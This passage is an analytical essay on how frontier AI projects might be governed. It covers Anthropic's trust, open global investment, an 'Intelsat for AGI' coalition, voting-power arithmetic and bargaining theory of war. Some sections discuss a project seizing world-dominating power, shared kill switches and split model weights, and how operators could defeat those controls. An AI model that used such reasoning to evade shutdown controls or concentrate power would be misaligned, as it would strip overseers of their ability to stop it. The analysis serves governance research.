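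Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. According to the company, existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The trustees' independence therefore depends a good deal on their character, and on whether they want to be independent of people they know and probably admire.

The rules for changing the trust's powers matter as much as the powers themselves. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-checked reference page, describes two ways to change them before November 2025. One required 75 per cent of certain shareholder votes, and the other required majorities among the founders and among holders of preferred stock. Stokel-Walker reports that a change under the listing documents needs substantial agreement from several parties. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concludes from the same documents that the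 founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

If that reading is right, Anthropic has given legal form to the kind of coalition that defeated OpenAI's board. Its leaders and staff could overrule the trustees without threatening to leave. This has some merit, since nobody outside the company elects the trustees and they could be foolish or biased. But it makes the trust weakest when the founders and staff are united in wanting to go ahead, which is the dispute that worries outsiders most. The trust would have more influence if the founders were divided, or if the pressure to go ahead came from investors.

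Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share disappears and the trust becomes the dominant voter. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will then also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. In thezvi's view, these changes will come well after Anthropic expects the most important advances in AI, so the trustees could gain their greatest authority after the decisions for which they were most needed.

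The public benefit duty is a weaker check. Experts interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the duty leaves the company wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. One of them, Stavros Gadinis, says Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that an ordinary company's directors could hardly refuse, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. The duty protects directors who choose caution over profit, but does much less to compel directors to make that choice.

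### A promise to accept oversight

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its main elements are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

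In Aghion and Tirole's model, executives have real authority mainly because the board is poorly informed, and an auditor could reduce that ignorance. But monitoring also requires penalties, and the accord gives outsiders no power to impose them. Even with an appointed official, a company could release the model despite the auditor's warning without breaking any legal duty under the accord.

California had more leverage over OpenAI because the company wanted the attorney general not to object to its restructuring, while the accord's signatories needed no such permission. Their promises may still be of some use, since breaking them would be embarrassing and the audits could help Congress write a binding law.

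### Open global investment

In Bostrom's open global investment model, companies develop AI and sell their shares worldwide, perhaps with each country's holdings capped at 20 per cent. Shares with extra votes might go only to founders or to citizens of countries that had accepted rules for responsible AI. The host government, probably the United States, could still block dangerous products and halt development. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

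Bostrom gives three main reasons for this model. Property law is old and well tested, so it may survive a crisis better than an institution designed for the purpose. Shareholding gives powerful people a reason to defend the arrangement. A Belmark pension fund with a tenth of Corvane would lose money if Belmark sabotaged the data centre, and a rival state with a share in the profits might race a little less hard. Finally, the model is close to existing practice, so it could start at once, whereas a treaty might take years.

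Anthropic's listing spreads the wealth from AI much more widely than control of it. Public investors can now share in the company's profits, but even if they bought every Class A share, they could not outvote the founders or choose most of the directors.

The most obvious objection is that wealth buys votes. According to figures Bostrom cites, the richest 1 per cent of people own almost half of the world's wealth. He replies that charities, religious organisations and sovereign wealth funds could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, and that governments would tax the profits. These measures would do more to spread the profits than to spread control. A Kenyan might receive a dividend through a charity, but the charity's managers would cast the votes. Bostrom compares fund managers with elected representatives, who also act for many people. But citizens can vote their representatives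 out, and someone with no savings has no comparable power over a fund.

The host state could also break its promises. Bostrom thinks this risk may be greater for AGI companies than for arms manufacturers, because AGI companies could make enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work. He suggests placing data centres and intellectual property abroad, writing protections into treaties, and relying on influential shareholders to oppose a seizure.

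These protections conflict with the regulation he also wants. The government has to be strong enough to shut the company down for safety reasons but too constrained to take it over. A safety order can also amount to a takeover. If Ardenia ordered Corvane to serve only the Ardenian army for the next two years, foreign shareholders would keep their shares but have no say over what the system did. Influential investors could resist such an order, but they could also resist a justified one that cost them money.

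Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI advances quickly. He compares the situation to a military campaign, in which commanders in the field have to use their own judgment. He suggests that the company hold regular meetings with officials or have government representatives inside it. A few executives and officials would then have most of the real authority, even if many people owned shares.

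### National and international projects

A government could instead run the project itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether the United States should run one. Congress would create a board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before training a much larger model or giving an existing one new uses inside the project. Decisions that might be irreversible would require a supermajority. The President could also order a halt alone.

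Choosing experts is a sensible answer to Aghion and Tirole's problem, because a board that understands safety reports is less likely to approve them without scrutiny. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had much weaker oversight. Four physicists advised the committee on nuclear policy, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Only a handful of leaders in Congress knew about the project. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it after Roosevelt's death made him President.

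The proposed board would rule only on technical safety and leave strategic uses to the rest of the government. A system that reliably obeyed the President could pass every safety test, whatever the President meant to do with it. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges the danger of concentrated power but does not address it. Other states would have no formal rights in such a project and could only exert pressure from outside.

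A coalition of governments adds checks of this kind, since each member has a reason to stop another from taking over. Forethought also expects a coalition to have a larger lead over competitors than a US project, which would give it more time to pause. Forethought lists bureaucracy and more opportunities for leaks among the drawbacks.

Aghion and Tirole's work suggests another drawback, which is that an agent with several principals gains real authority. Suppose nine governments oversee Corvane, and a thorough inspection would cost 20 million and bring benefits worth 90 million, divided equally. Each government would gain 10 million, so none would pay for the inspection alone, and each might hope that another would. A common inspectorate with its own budget would solve this problem, but the members would still have to agree on what to do with its findings, and Corvane could carry on until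 they did.

A United Nations project would have more legitimacy, and China would be more likely to join, but Forethought considers it less feasible and more vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. Bostrom adds that it would be hard to keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. A UN project would spread formal authority most widely, but if the Security Council could not agree, the people already running the system would decide by default what it did next.

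### Could the first project become a world government?

Forethought argues that the first AGI project could become a world government, starting from the assumption that developers can make AI follow their instructions. If they can, the project's governing board would control its AI, because the board by default makes the final decision on those instructions.

The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI greatly accelerates AI research and AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. Unless others acted quickly to stop it, the project might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely. The project itself would then decide whether to keep its power or give some back, for example by sharing the model weights.

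According to Forethought, the argument depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and how far it can go without outside help. For example, if AI capability doubles every year, a project six months ahead of its rival is 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the project 64 times as capable. But if the monthly doubling stops after three months, the project is only 8 times as capable, and the rival catches up six months later. These multiples measure capability on an abstract scale and are a poor guide to military power, which also requires factories, materials and time to build.

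Concentration matters just as much, because Belmark can stop the process only while Ardenia still needs its chips. Competition in 2026 is some evidence against a concentrated explosion. thezvi describes Anthropic losing ground to OpenAI in the third quarter and then regaining the lead with a new model. A lead that changes hands within months does not look like a path to world domination, although it could become one if AI began to speed up research much more than it does now.

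Forethought claims only that nobody can rule out fast, sustained and concentrated progress. This justifies preparing for such progress, but not letting the possibility decide every question about how to organise a project.

The type of project also affects the risk that it becomes a world government. A company is the least likely to become one, because its own state starts with far more force and can monitor it and take it over. A national project has no government above it that could do this, but other countries could threaten war or withhold essential equipment to get access to the weights. An international coalition would be harder for outsiders to stop, because it would have more military power, could control the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer potential opponents.

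Forethought prefers a coalition, even though this form of project would face the weakest outside checks. It relies on the members to restrain one another, since outsiders no longer could. It also expects a government to seize any private project that came close to such power, probably in haste and without involving other countries. If so, the choice between a company and a government project may be partly an illusion. Bostrom hopes that shareholders would prevent the seizure, but he and Forethought both think a government would be tempted to try.

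### Backing rights with hardware

If no court can enforce a member's rights, it might be possible to build some of them into the equipment. Forethought would put half of its proposed coalition's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, so that a state that seized the data centres on its own territory would get only part of the total. But with half the machines, a state could still complete a training run in roughly eight months that would take four on all of them. Each additional site also needs guarding, and thieves who copied the weights at any one site would have the whole model.

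The shared kill switches in Forethought's proposal would let the other members respond to a seizure, though the proposal does not specify whether one leader could use them alone. Bostrom describes a version that no single country could use to stop everything. Each country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends the data centres a signed message, and the machines run only as long as enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to halt the work.

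Making the machines depend on regular messages to keep running is better than using a switch that waits for an order to stop. Ardenia's soldiers could block a stop order by cutting the cables, but cutting them under this design would shut the machines down. Whoever holds the building can still try to modify the hardware so that it no longer checks for messages, and the protection lasts only until they succeed.

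Shared switches may also conflict with security against theft. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends disconnecting the data centres from outside networks, which would rule out a remote shutdown. Even the President would have to give the order through a designated person on site. A project might be able to receive signed messages by courier or through a one-way link, but it would have to defend each of those channels too.

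If the founders also split the encrypted weights among themselves, a thief who broke into one member's vault would get nothing usable, and Ardenia could not quietly unlock a stored copy for its own army. But the system has to use the weights to run, and the people operating the data centre could copy them then unless the chips can keep them sealed even from operators. Splitting the weights also does not stop anyone with the code, data, engineers and enough chips from training a new model.

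All these controls can stop or delay the system, but they cannot make it serve Belmark as well as Ardenia. They also have to work in time. If Ardenia had already used the system for a year to design and build weapons, it would still have them after Belmark switched off the data centre.

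## How voting rules and vetoes divide power

Ardenia, Belmark and Corvane each have a seat on the board, but they still have to choose a voting rule. Their choice could affect them more than the number of votes each gets, because the rule determines who can pass a decision and who can block one.

### Protection and delay

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the basic trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which applies economic reasoning to constitutions. Raising a voting threshold makes it less likely that other people will adopt decisions that harm a person bound by the rule, but it also means more time spent bargaining and more good proposals that fail. The best rule for her minimizes the combined losses from harmful decisions, bargaining and failed proposals.

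For example, Belmark might expect simple majority rule to cost it 40 billion a year through decisions it opposes and 5 billion through delay. A two-thirds rule might cost it 20 billion and 12 billion, and unanimity might cost it nothing through opposed decisions but 60 billion through delay. The two-thirds rule would then be best for Belmark, with a total cost of 32 billion. Ardenia expects to win most votes, so it needs less protection and might prefer a simple majority. Nobody could estimate such figures with any confidence, but the reasoning explains why many charters set different thresholds for different subjects. Some delay is worth accepting in decisions about the alignment target, where a mistake could do lasting harm, but less so in minor matters such as running the canteen.

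Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply this reasoning to states. They call the two costs exploitation costs and decision costs, according to Hadshar's *Lit review of some international organisations* (2026), a rough survey that draws partly on conversations with language models. Unanimity removes the risk of exploitation but can make decisions very slow. Suppose a plan would bring eight governments 10 billion each and cost a ninth 20 billion. The net gain would be 60 billion, but the ninth will veto the plan unless the others pay it at least 20 billion, and it can hold out for almost 80 billion. A government that would gain from the plan can also threaten a veto to get a larger share.

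States have nevertheless chosen unanimity quite often. Hadshar cites a dataset of about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Around 45 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. An AI project run by nine allies would be small and concerned with security, so each member might well ask for a veto.

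A right to leave can partly replace a veto. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans analysed organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more often in those that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that decide unanimously. They suggest that weak states want a free exit as insurance against later policy changes. This insurance would protect Belmark less in an AI project, because it could leave the charter but would still have to live next to Ardenia and its system.

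Posner and Sykes find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, and they blame the difficulty of the design problem more than the selfishness of great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and pay the square of the number they buy. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Each extra vote costs more than the one before, so a state that cares twice as much about the outcome buys roughly twice as many. Having to pay discourages governments from exaggerating their stakes, which they would have reason to do under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's stake-weighted votes. But a rich state can spend much more than a poor one that cares just as much. Posner and Sykes also think the system may be too new or unusual for states to adopt soon.

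### Why votes are a poor measure of power

Suppose Ardenia has 50 votes, Belmark 49 and Corvane 1, and a decision needs 51. Ardenia can win with Belmark, with Corvane or with both. Belmark and Corvane have only 50 votes together, so they cannot win without Ardenia. Belmark has 49 times as many votes as Corvane, but the two are equally useful to Ardenia as partners.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who published it in 1965, measures this. It counts the winning coalitions in which a member is critical, meaning that the coalition would lose if that member left. If *s*ᵢ is the number of such coalitions for member *i*, the member's share of power is

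*s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

Ardenia is critical in all three winning coalitions. Belmark is critical only when it is Ardenia's sole partner, and the same is true of Corvane. Ardenia therefore has 3/5 of the power, and Belmark and Corvane have 1/5 each. If the threshold rose from 51 to 52 and each state kept the same number of votes, Ardenia and Corvane could no longer win together. Ardenia and Belmark would then have half the power each, and Corvane would have none.

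The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but in practice some are more likely than others. If Corvane always sides with Ardenia because Ardenia supplies its electricity, Ardenia in effect has 51 votes and Belmark has no power. The index also doesn't account for what happens when a vote fails, and a veto helps whichever state prefers that outcome. Under a two-thirds rule, Ardenia and Belmark could each block any proposal. If every new training run needs approval, Belmark can prevent one by voting no. If training continues until the board votes to stop it, Ardenia can keep it going by voting no.

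### Intelsat under American control

O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe a recurring dispute over votes in international organisations. Rich states demand more power because they pay more, while poor states argue that sovereign states are equal. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its AGI project, started close to the rich states' position and moved partly away from it within a decade.

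The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone. According to Forethought, it chose to work with partners mainly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a network on other countries would have undermined that. It also needed other governments to build ground stations or let Americans build them. US officials avoided negotiating through the United Nations, where they expected developing countries to want one vote per state, and instead dealt with a small group of allies. They insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans.

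Each member of Intelsat had a quota, which set its votes and its share of the costs and ownership. The negotiators based the quotas on estimated telephone traffic. They included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The treaty text, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists an American quota of 61.0 per cent. Countries that joined later could take at most 17 per cent of the total, and everyone else's quota would shrink in proportion. The United States would therefore keep a majority of at least about 50.6 per cent (83 per cent of 61). Forethought gives the original quota as 60.1 per cent, probably through a swap of digits, and from that figure the United States could have dropped to 49.9 per cent and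 lost its majority.

The United States held a majority of the votes, so it could win any ordinary decision alone. But on fourteen listed subjects, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. The list included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches and the charges for using the system, so the United States could do little of importance without support from other members. Those members had only 39 votes between them, too few to pass anything on the list by themselves.

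Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes. To get the 12.5 votes it needed from other members, the United States had to win at least 4 from Europe, which Britain, France or West Germany could each have supplied. The Europeans could block a proposal if they all refused. After 60 days without agreement, however, the requirement fell to 8.5 for the four subjects that mattered most to building the first global network: the type of satellite, the budget, contracts and launches. The three non-European allies could then supply all the votes the United States needed. The Europeans could not have prevented this by staying away, because a quorum also required only 8.5 votes beyond those of the largest member.

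As new members joined, it became easier for the United States to find the 12.5 votes it needed from other countries. That was about a third of the votes other countries held at the start, but it would be only a quarter if newcomers took their full 17 per cent.

In practice, Intelsat's governing committee took most decisions unanimously. The voting rules could still matter, because a government that expects to lose a vote has good reason to settle beforehand. The United States also had influence before any vote. COMSAT, a company that Congress had set up, cast the American votes and managed the whole system. It recommended the type of satellite, drew up the annual budgets and supervised the contractors. In Fama and Jensen's terms, COMSAT initiated and implemented most decisions, and nobody could ratify an important one without it.

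### What changed in 1973

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans hoped to get a better deal later. The United States cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, because they work with simpler ground stations and would make it easier to serve developing countries. Once Intelsat had built that network, control mattered less to the United States.

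The 1964 agreement set 1 January 1970 as the target date for the new rules. They took effect in February 1973, and the old rules applied until then, so the United States kept its majority three years longer than planned.

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) based votes on each member's actual use of the satellites but capped each governor's share at 40 per cent and divided any excess equally among the other governors. If the United States accounted for 52 per cent of use and the board had twenty governors, the other nineteen would each gain about 0.63 percentage points. A governor with 1 per cent of the votes would then have 63 per cent more votes, while one with 10 per cent would have only 6 per cent more.

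Substantive decisions now needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their votes. The second option ended the United States' veto. With 40 per cent of the votes, it could block a proposal under the first option alone, but it needed three other governors to block one under the second.

| | 1964 rules | 1973 rules |
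|---|---|---|
| US votes | 61 per cent, falling to no less than 50.6 | At most 40 per cent |
| Could the US pass a decision alone? | Yes, except on fourteen subjects | No |
| Could the US block a decision alone? | Yes | No, it needed three other governors |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |

The new agreement also gave poor states some of the equality they wanted. Each state had one vote in an Assembly of Parties, which decided on treaty amendments and could make recommendations about general policy. The board, with its weighted votes, kept control of budgets, contracts and satellites.

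### The Monetary Fund and the seabed

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress, gives larger economies more votes. It requires 85 per cent of the votes to amend its rules or change members' quotas, which largely determine their votes. Any member with more than 15 per cent can therefore block such a change, and Hadshar notes that only the United States has that large a share. The United States can veto a reduction in its own power even if every other country supports one. It was in a weaker position under the 1964 Intelsat agreement, because it had promised in advance to negotiate new rules.

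The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, protects minorities without weighted votes. Its council has 36 members in four chambers. Three chambers of four members each represent the largest consumers of the relevant minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, and the main exporters of those minerals from mines on land. The fourth represents developing countries. Most substantive decisions need two thirds of the whole council, and a majority in any chamber can block them. Three investor states can therefore stop a proposal that the other 33 members support.

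Hadshar says the United States is absent because it wanted weighted votes. This is probably too simple, since the US government signed the 1994 agreement that introduced the chambers but the Senate never ratified it. Chambers suit a body whose members have clearly different interests. An AI project could have a chamber for chip-making states, for example. But the members would have to agree on who belonged in it, and new uses of AI might soon make the division obsolete.

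### Who could win a vote in "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's proposal, calls the project "Intelsat for AGI". Its nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Countries would vote according to their equity, or ownership share, in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

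With 52 per cent, the United States could win every ordinary vote and block any major decision, such as when to deploy a model. Passing a major decision is harder to analyse. The nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just enough for a two-thirds majority of all the equity.

The draft treaty leaves unclear whether equity without votes counts towards the total. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares did not count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and would reach two thirds alone. The 10 per cent for countries in good standing raises the same problem. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, and it gives seats on the governing board to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. Most countries receiving the free equity would have far less than 1 per cent each and would have invested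 nothing.

Forethought does not work through these cases, but the arithmetic is simple:

| Who can vote | Does non-voting equity count? | US share | What the US still needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing and countries that buy all 23 per cent | There is none | 52.0 per cent | 14.7 of the other 48 points |
| Founders and countries in good standing | No | 67.5 per cent | Nothing |
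| Founders only | No | 77.6 per cent | Nothing |
| Founders only | Yes | 52.0 per cent | 14.7 of the other founders' 15 points |

Small changes could also matter a lot. In the second case, the United States would lose its two-thirds majority once other countries bought more than one of the 23 points on sale.

As a further safeguard, MacAskill's main text requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement. Amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so under that draft a United States with two thirds of the votes could rewrite the treaty on its own.

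With the safeguard, the United States would need five other founders even if it had enough votes alone. Any four of the other eight could therefore block a major decision, so the four chip-supplying states could do so together. The United States could combine with at least five of the eight in 93 ways. It would be needed in all 93, and each ally would be needed in 35. The Banzhaf index therefore gives the United States 25 per cent of the power, compared with 100 per cent without the safeguard, and each ally a little over 9 per cent.

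In the last case in the table, a major decision would need the agreement of every founder with more than a third of a point. If the eight allies had equal shares, each would have a veto, and New Zealand would have as much power over major decisions as the United States. The American share of power over these decisions could be 100, 25 or 11 per cent, depending on how lawyers completed the draft.

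These figures overstate the allies' independence, because several of them rely on the United States for their defence. The figures also apply only to major decisions. The draft treaty requires a two-thirds majority for "constraints" on the AI's constitution, such as a rule against making the AI loyal to one country or person. The United States could presumably use a simple majority to settle everything the constraints left open. A constitution could comply with a ban on favouring any one country and still reflect mostly American views about free speech or the use of force.

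### Fixed weights and American primacy

Fixed weights would stop a country from gaining votes by multiplying its digital citizens or, as Forethought adds, by using artificial wombs and robots to raise more children. Weights based on use, as in the later Intelsat, would have the same weakness as weights based on population, because a country could run its AI systems more to gain votes. Under the proposal, half of the equity for countries in good standing still follows population, so a country could try to gain from population growth, but at most 5 points would be at stake.

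The argument for weighted votes is that one vote per country would give small countries too much power. Forethought claims that under this rule, around 100 countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The number seems closer to 60 if we count only members of the United Nations, but the objection still has some force. Forethought's own weights also do badly by this measure. The eight other founders together have about 415 million people and the United States has about 340 million, yet the United States would have more than four times as many votes per person.

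Forethought defends the American majority mainly as feasible. The United States leads in AI, and the most likely alternative to an international project is American control without any formal check. Letting the United States settle ordinary matters alone would also make decisions faster. In return for joining an international project, it would get help with the costs, access to foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Allies could form a coalition before negotiations began and threaten to withhold chips or build a rival project, as European countries built Airbus when they feared an American monopoly in airliners.

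The argument from feasibility supports some American advantage, but not these numbers. In 1964, when European governments had no realistic way to build a rival satellite system, the other founders still got 39 per cent of the votes. The proposal offers the other founders 15 per cent, although Forethought thinks the United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites. The allies could reasonably ask for much more, or at least insist that the treaty include the requirement for six founders.

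MacAskill admits that the arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. A summary of his interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, describes the multilateral project mainly as a safer alternative to a purely American one, not necessarily as ideal. He has also become less sure that an international project is desirable, because he now expects a milder intelligence explosion and thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment, as he explains in notes to the version that Forethought posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

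Forethought invites China to join, but not as a founder, because the United States would probably refuse to accept that. To make Chinese membership more likely, Forethought does not make Taiwan a founder either, even though it describes Taiwan's chip manufacturing as irreplaceable for now. As a member, China would have to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. This would mean giving up an independent AI programme, which is probably its best protection against American dominance. In return it could buy at most 23 per cent of the votes, so the founders could outvote it whenever they agreed.

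Chinese membership could also worry the smaller founders. If China bought all 23 points, it and the United States would together have 75 per cent of the votes. Under the appendix alone, they could change the AI's constitution over the objections of every other founder. The requirement for six founders would prevent this, which is another reason to put it in the treaty.

### Are satellites a good model for AGI?

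Forethought presents Intelsat as proof that governments can quickly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value together. The first agreement came two years after Congress created COMSAT, and the network covered the world by 1969. Intelsat is good evidence that a powerful state will sometimes accept limits on its votes when it could have acted alone. But it is a single case, and the technology could not give its owner control over the other members.

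The costs are also very different. The 1964 agreement estimated the cost of the satellites and their control equipment at 200 million dollars. Forethought thinks a single training run could cost 1 trillion dollars by the end of this decade. If the eight smaller founders paid equal shares, New Zealand would owe nearly 19 billion dollars for that run (around 7 per cent of its annual output), so it might prefer to pay less and accept fewer votes.

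Military and civilian uses were easier to separate for satellites than they are for AI. Governments set up their own classified satellite systems, so Intelsat could handle mostly civilian traffic. An AI model that can plan a factory's deliveries may also be able to plan an army's, and export controls could prevent the United States from sharing it even with allies. Forethought replies that a small membership would reduce the problem, and that AI might itself help monitor how members use the models.

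American dominance in satellites declined, as the negotiators had expected, and by the 1980s Intelsat faced competition from regional systems. Forethought also acknowledges that the balance of power in AI could move in the opposite direction. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage may grow, and the United States would then have less reason to give up later control in return for freedom to act at the start.

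The technology reinforced Intelsat's voting rules. A satellite call to France needs a ground station in France, so the United States still needed its partners after the satellites were in orbit. An AI model can run without foreign partners once the data centres are equipped, unless the shared switches and split model weights in Forethought's plan work as intended.

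## Why actors of similar strength may fight rather than agree

A vote settles a dispute only if the losing side accepts the result. If Belmark loses the vote on its one-year pause, it can send hackers into the data centre, and Ardenia can answer with soldiers. Both would lose something in the fight, whoever won, so they should prefer to agree beforehand on a division like the one a fight would produce, without those losses.

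### The range of acceptable deals

According to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the central puzzle about war is why actors fight when both would do better by agreeing. In his example, two people can split 100 dollars if they agree on how to do it. Either can fight instead, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 30 dollars to each on average (half of 100, minus 20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than 30.

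More generally, suppose the stake is worth 1, A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. Both sides prefer peace if A's share lies between

*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, so such settlements exist whenever fighting would harm both sides. A stronger state can demand more because its higher probability of winning, *p*, shifts the whole range in its favor, but its strength does not explain why it would have to fight for the larger share.

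This result holds only if leaders dislike gambling. A leader who prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half may refuse every deal in the range, and Fearon mentions Hitler as a possible example. Fearon also treats each state as a single actor, which leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while their citizens bear the burden. Even without such leaders, negotiations can fail because the sides hide information, nobody can enforce their promises, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over.

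### Hidden strength and hidden costs

If both people in Fearon's example were certain of winning, each would value a fight at 80 dollars, and no split of the 100 dollars could satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so their disagreement must come from something only one of them knows. There must also be a reason they cannot tell each other.

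Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 after Russia, believing that Japan would not dare to attack, refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japanese intelligence understood both armies much better than the Russians did, but Japan could not use this knowledge in the talks. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them stop it. Corvane would have similar trouble proving that its system could shut down Belmark's power grid, because Belmark would repair the weakness as soon as it saw the proof.

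A side can also hide how much a fight would hurt it. Suppose Ardenia and Belmark are evenly matched in a dispute over 100 billion, and Ardenia makes one final demand. A fight would cost Ardenia 10 billion. It would cost Belmark either 5 or 40 billion, and Ardenia thinks these equally likely. Belmark would accept a demand for 55 billion in either case, but would accept a demand for 90 billion only if its costs were high. If Ardenia demands 90 billion, it is equally likely to get that sum or to end up in a fight, which is worth 40 billion to it on average. Demanding 90 billion therefore brings Ardenia an average of 65 billion, more than the 55 billion it could get without fighting, so it makes the larger demand and accepts a 50 per cent risk of war.

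Belmark could announce that its costs were low, but it would say so even if they were high, so Ardenia would learn nothing. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind such announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war. To be believed, Belmark would have to do something that a state with high costs would not dare to do, such as mobilising its army, and that could itself start the war.

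Fearon admits a weakness in part of this account. If hidden military strength often mattered, a rival's refusal to back down should make leaders less confident of winning, but he knew of no clear case where it had. Leaders do, however, often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight.

Actors of similar strength need time to reach an agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy, who wrote that if the American government had had only 24 hours to decide during the Cuban missile crisis, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

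### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fail to agree if one would later gain by breaking the deal, which is called a commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone.

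States may also find no deal that both prefer to fighting if striking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose that whoever attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of winning a stake worth 100, and that each side loses 10 by fighting. Either side can expect 55 from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 55 to keep the peace, but there is only 100 to share. Fearon doubts that this often causes war on its own. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly that attacking first brought an advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes other problems harder to solve.

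He considers preventive war more common. A declining state attacks now because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even if it never attacked, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary had much to lose. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later.

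Some concessions themselves shift power toward the side that receives them. In 1939 Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. If Belmark settled a quarrel by giving Ardenia its chip designs, it would have less to bargain with in the next one.

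### How lock-in makes the problem worse

Suppose Ardenia and Belmark disagree over the present period, worth 1, and a later period, worth *F*. If they fight now, each has a 0.5 chance of winning. If they wait, Ardenia's AI improves and Belmark's chance falls to 0.1. Each side takes a one-time loss of 0.1 if they fight, and the winner takes everything from then on.

If Belmark fights now, it can expect 0.5(1 + *F*) − 0.1. Ardenia can offer Belmark the whole of the present to persuade it to wait, but Ardenia cannot bind itself to any promise about the later period. Once Ardenia is stronger, it can expect 0.9*F* − 0.1 from a fight, so it will concede at most the remainder, 0.1*F* + 0.1. It may concede as little as 0.1*F* − 0.1, which is what Belmark could then expect from a fight.

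| Belmark's choice | Later period worth 1 | Later period worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Wait, and get the worst later terms | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Wait, and get the best later terms | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Belmark waits if the later period is worth no more than the present, even if it expects hard bargaining. If the later period is worth nine times as much, it fights even when it expects Ardenia to offer the best terms it can. Under those terms, Belmark switches from waiting to fighting when the later period is worth 1.75 times as much as the present (*F* = 1.75).

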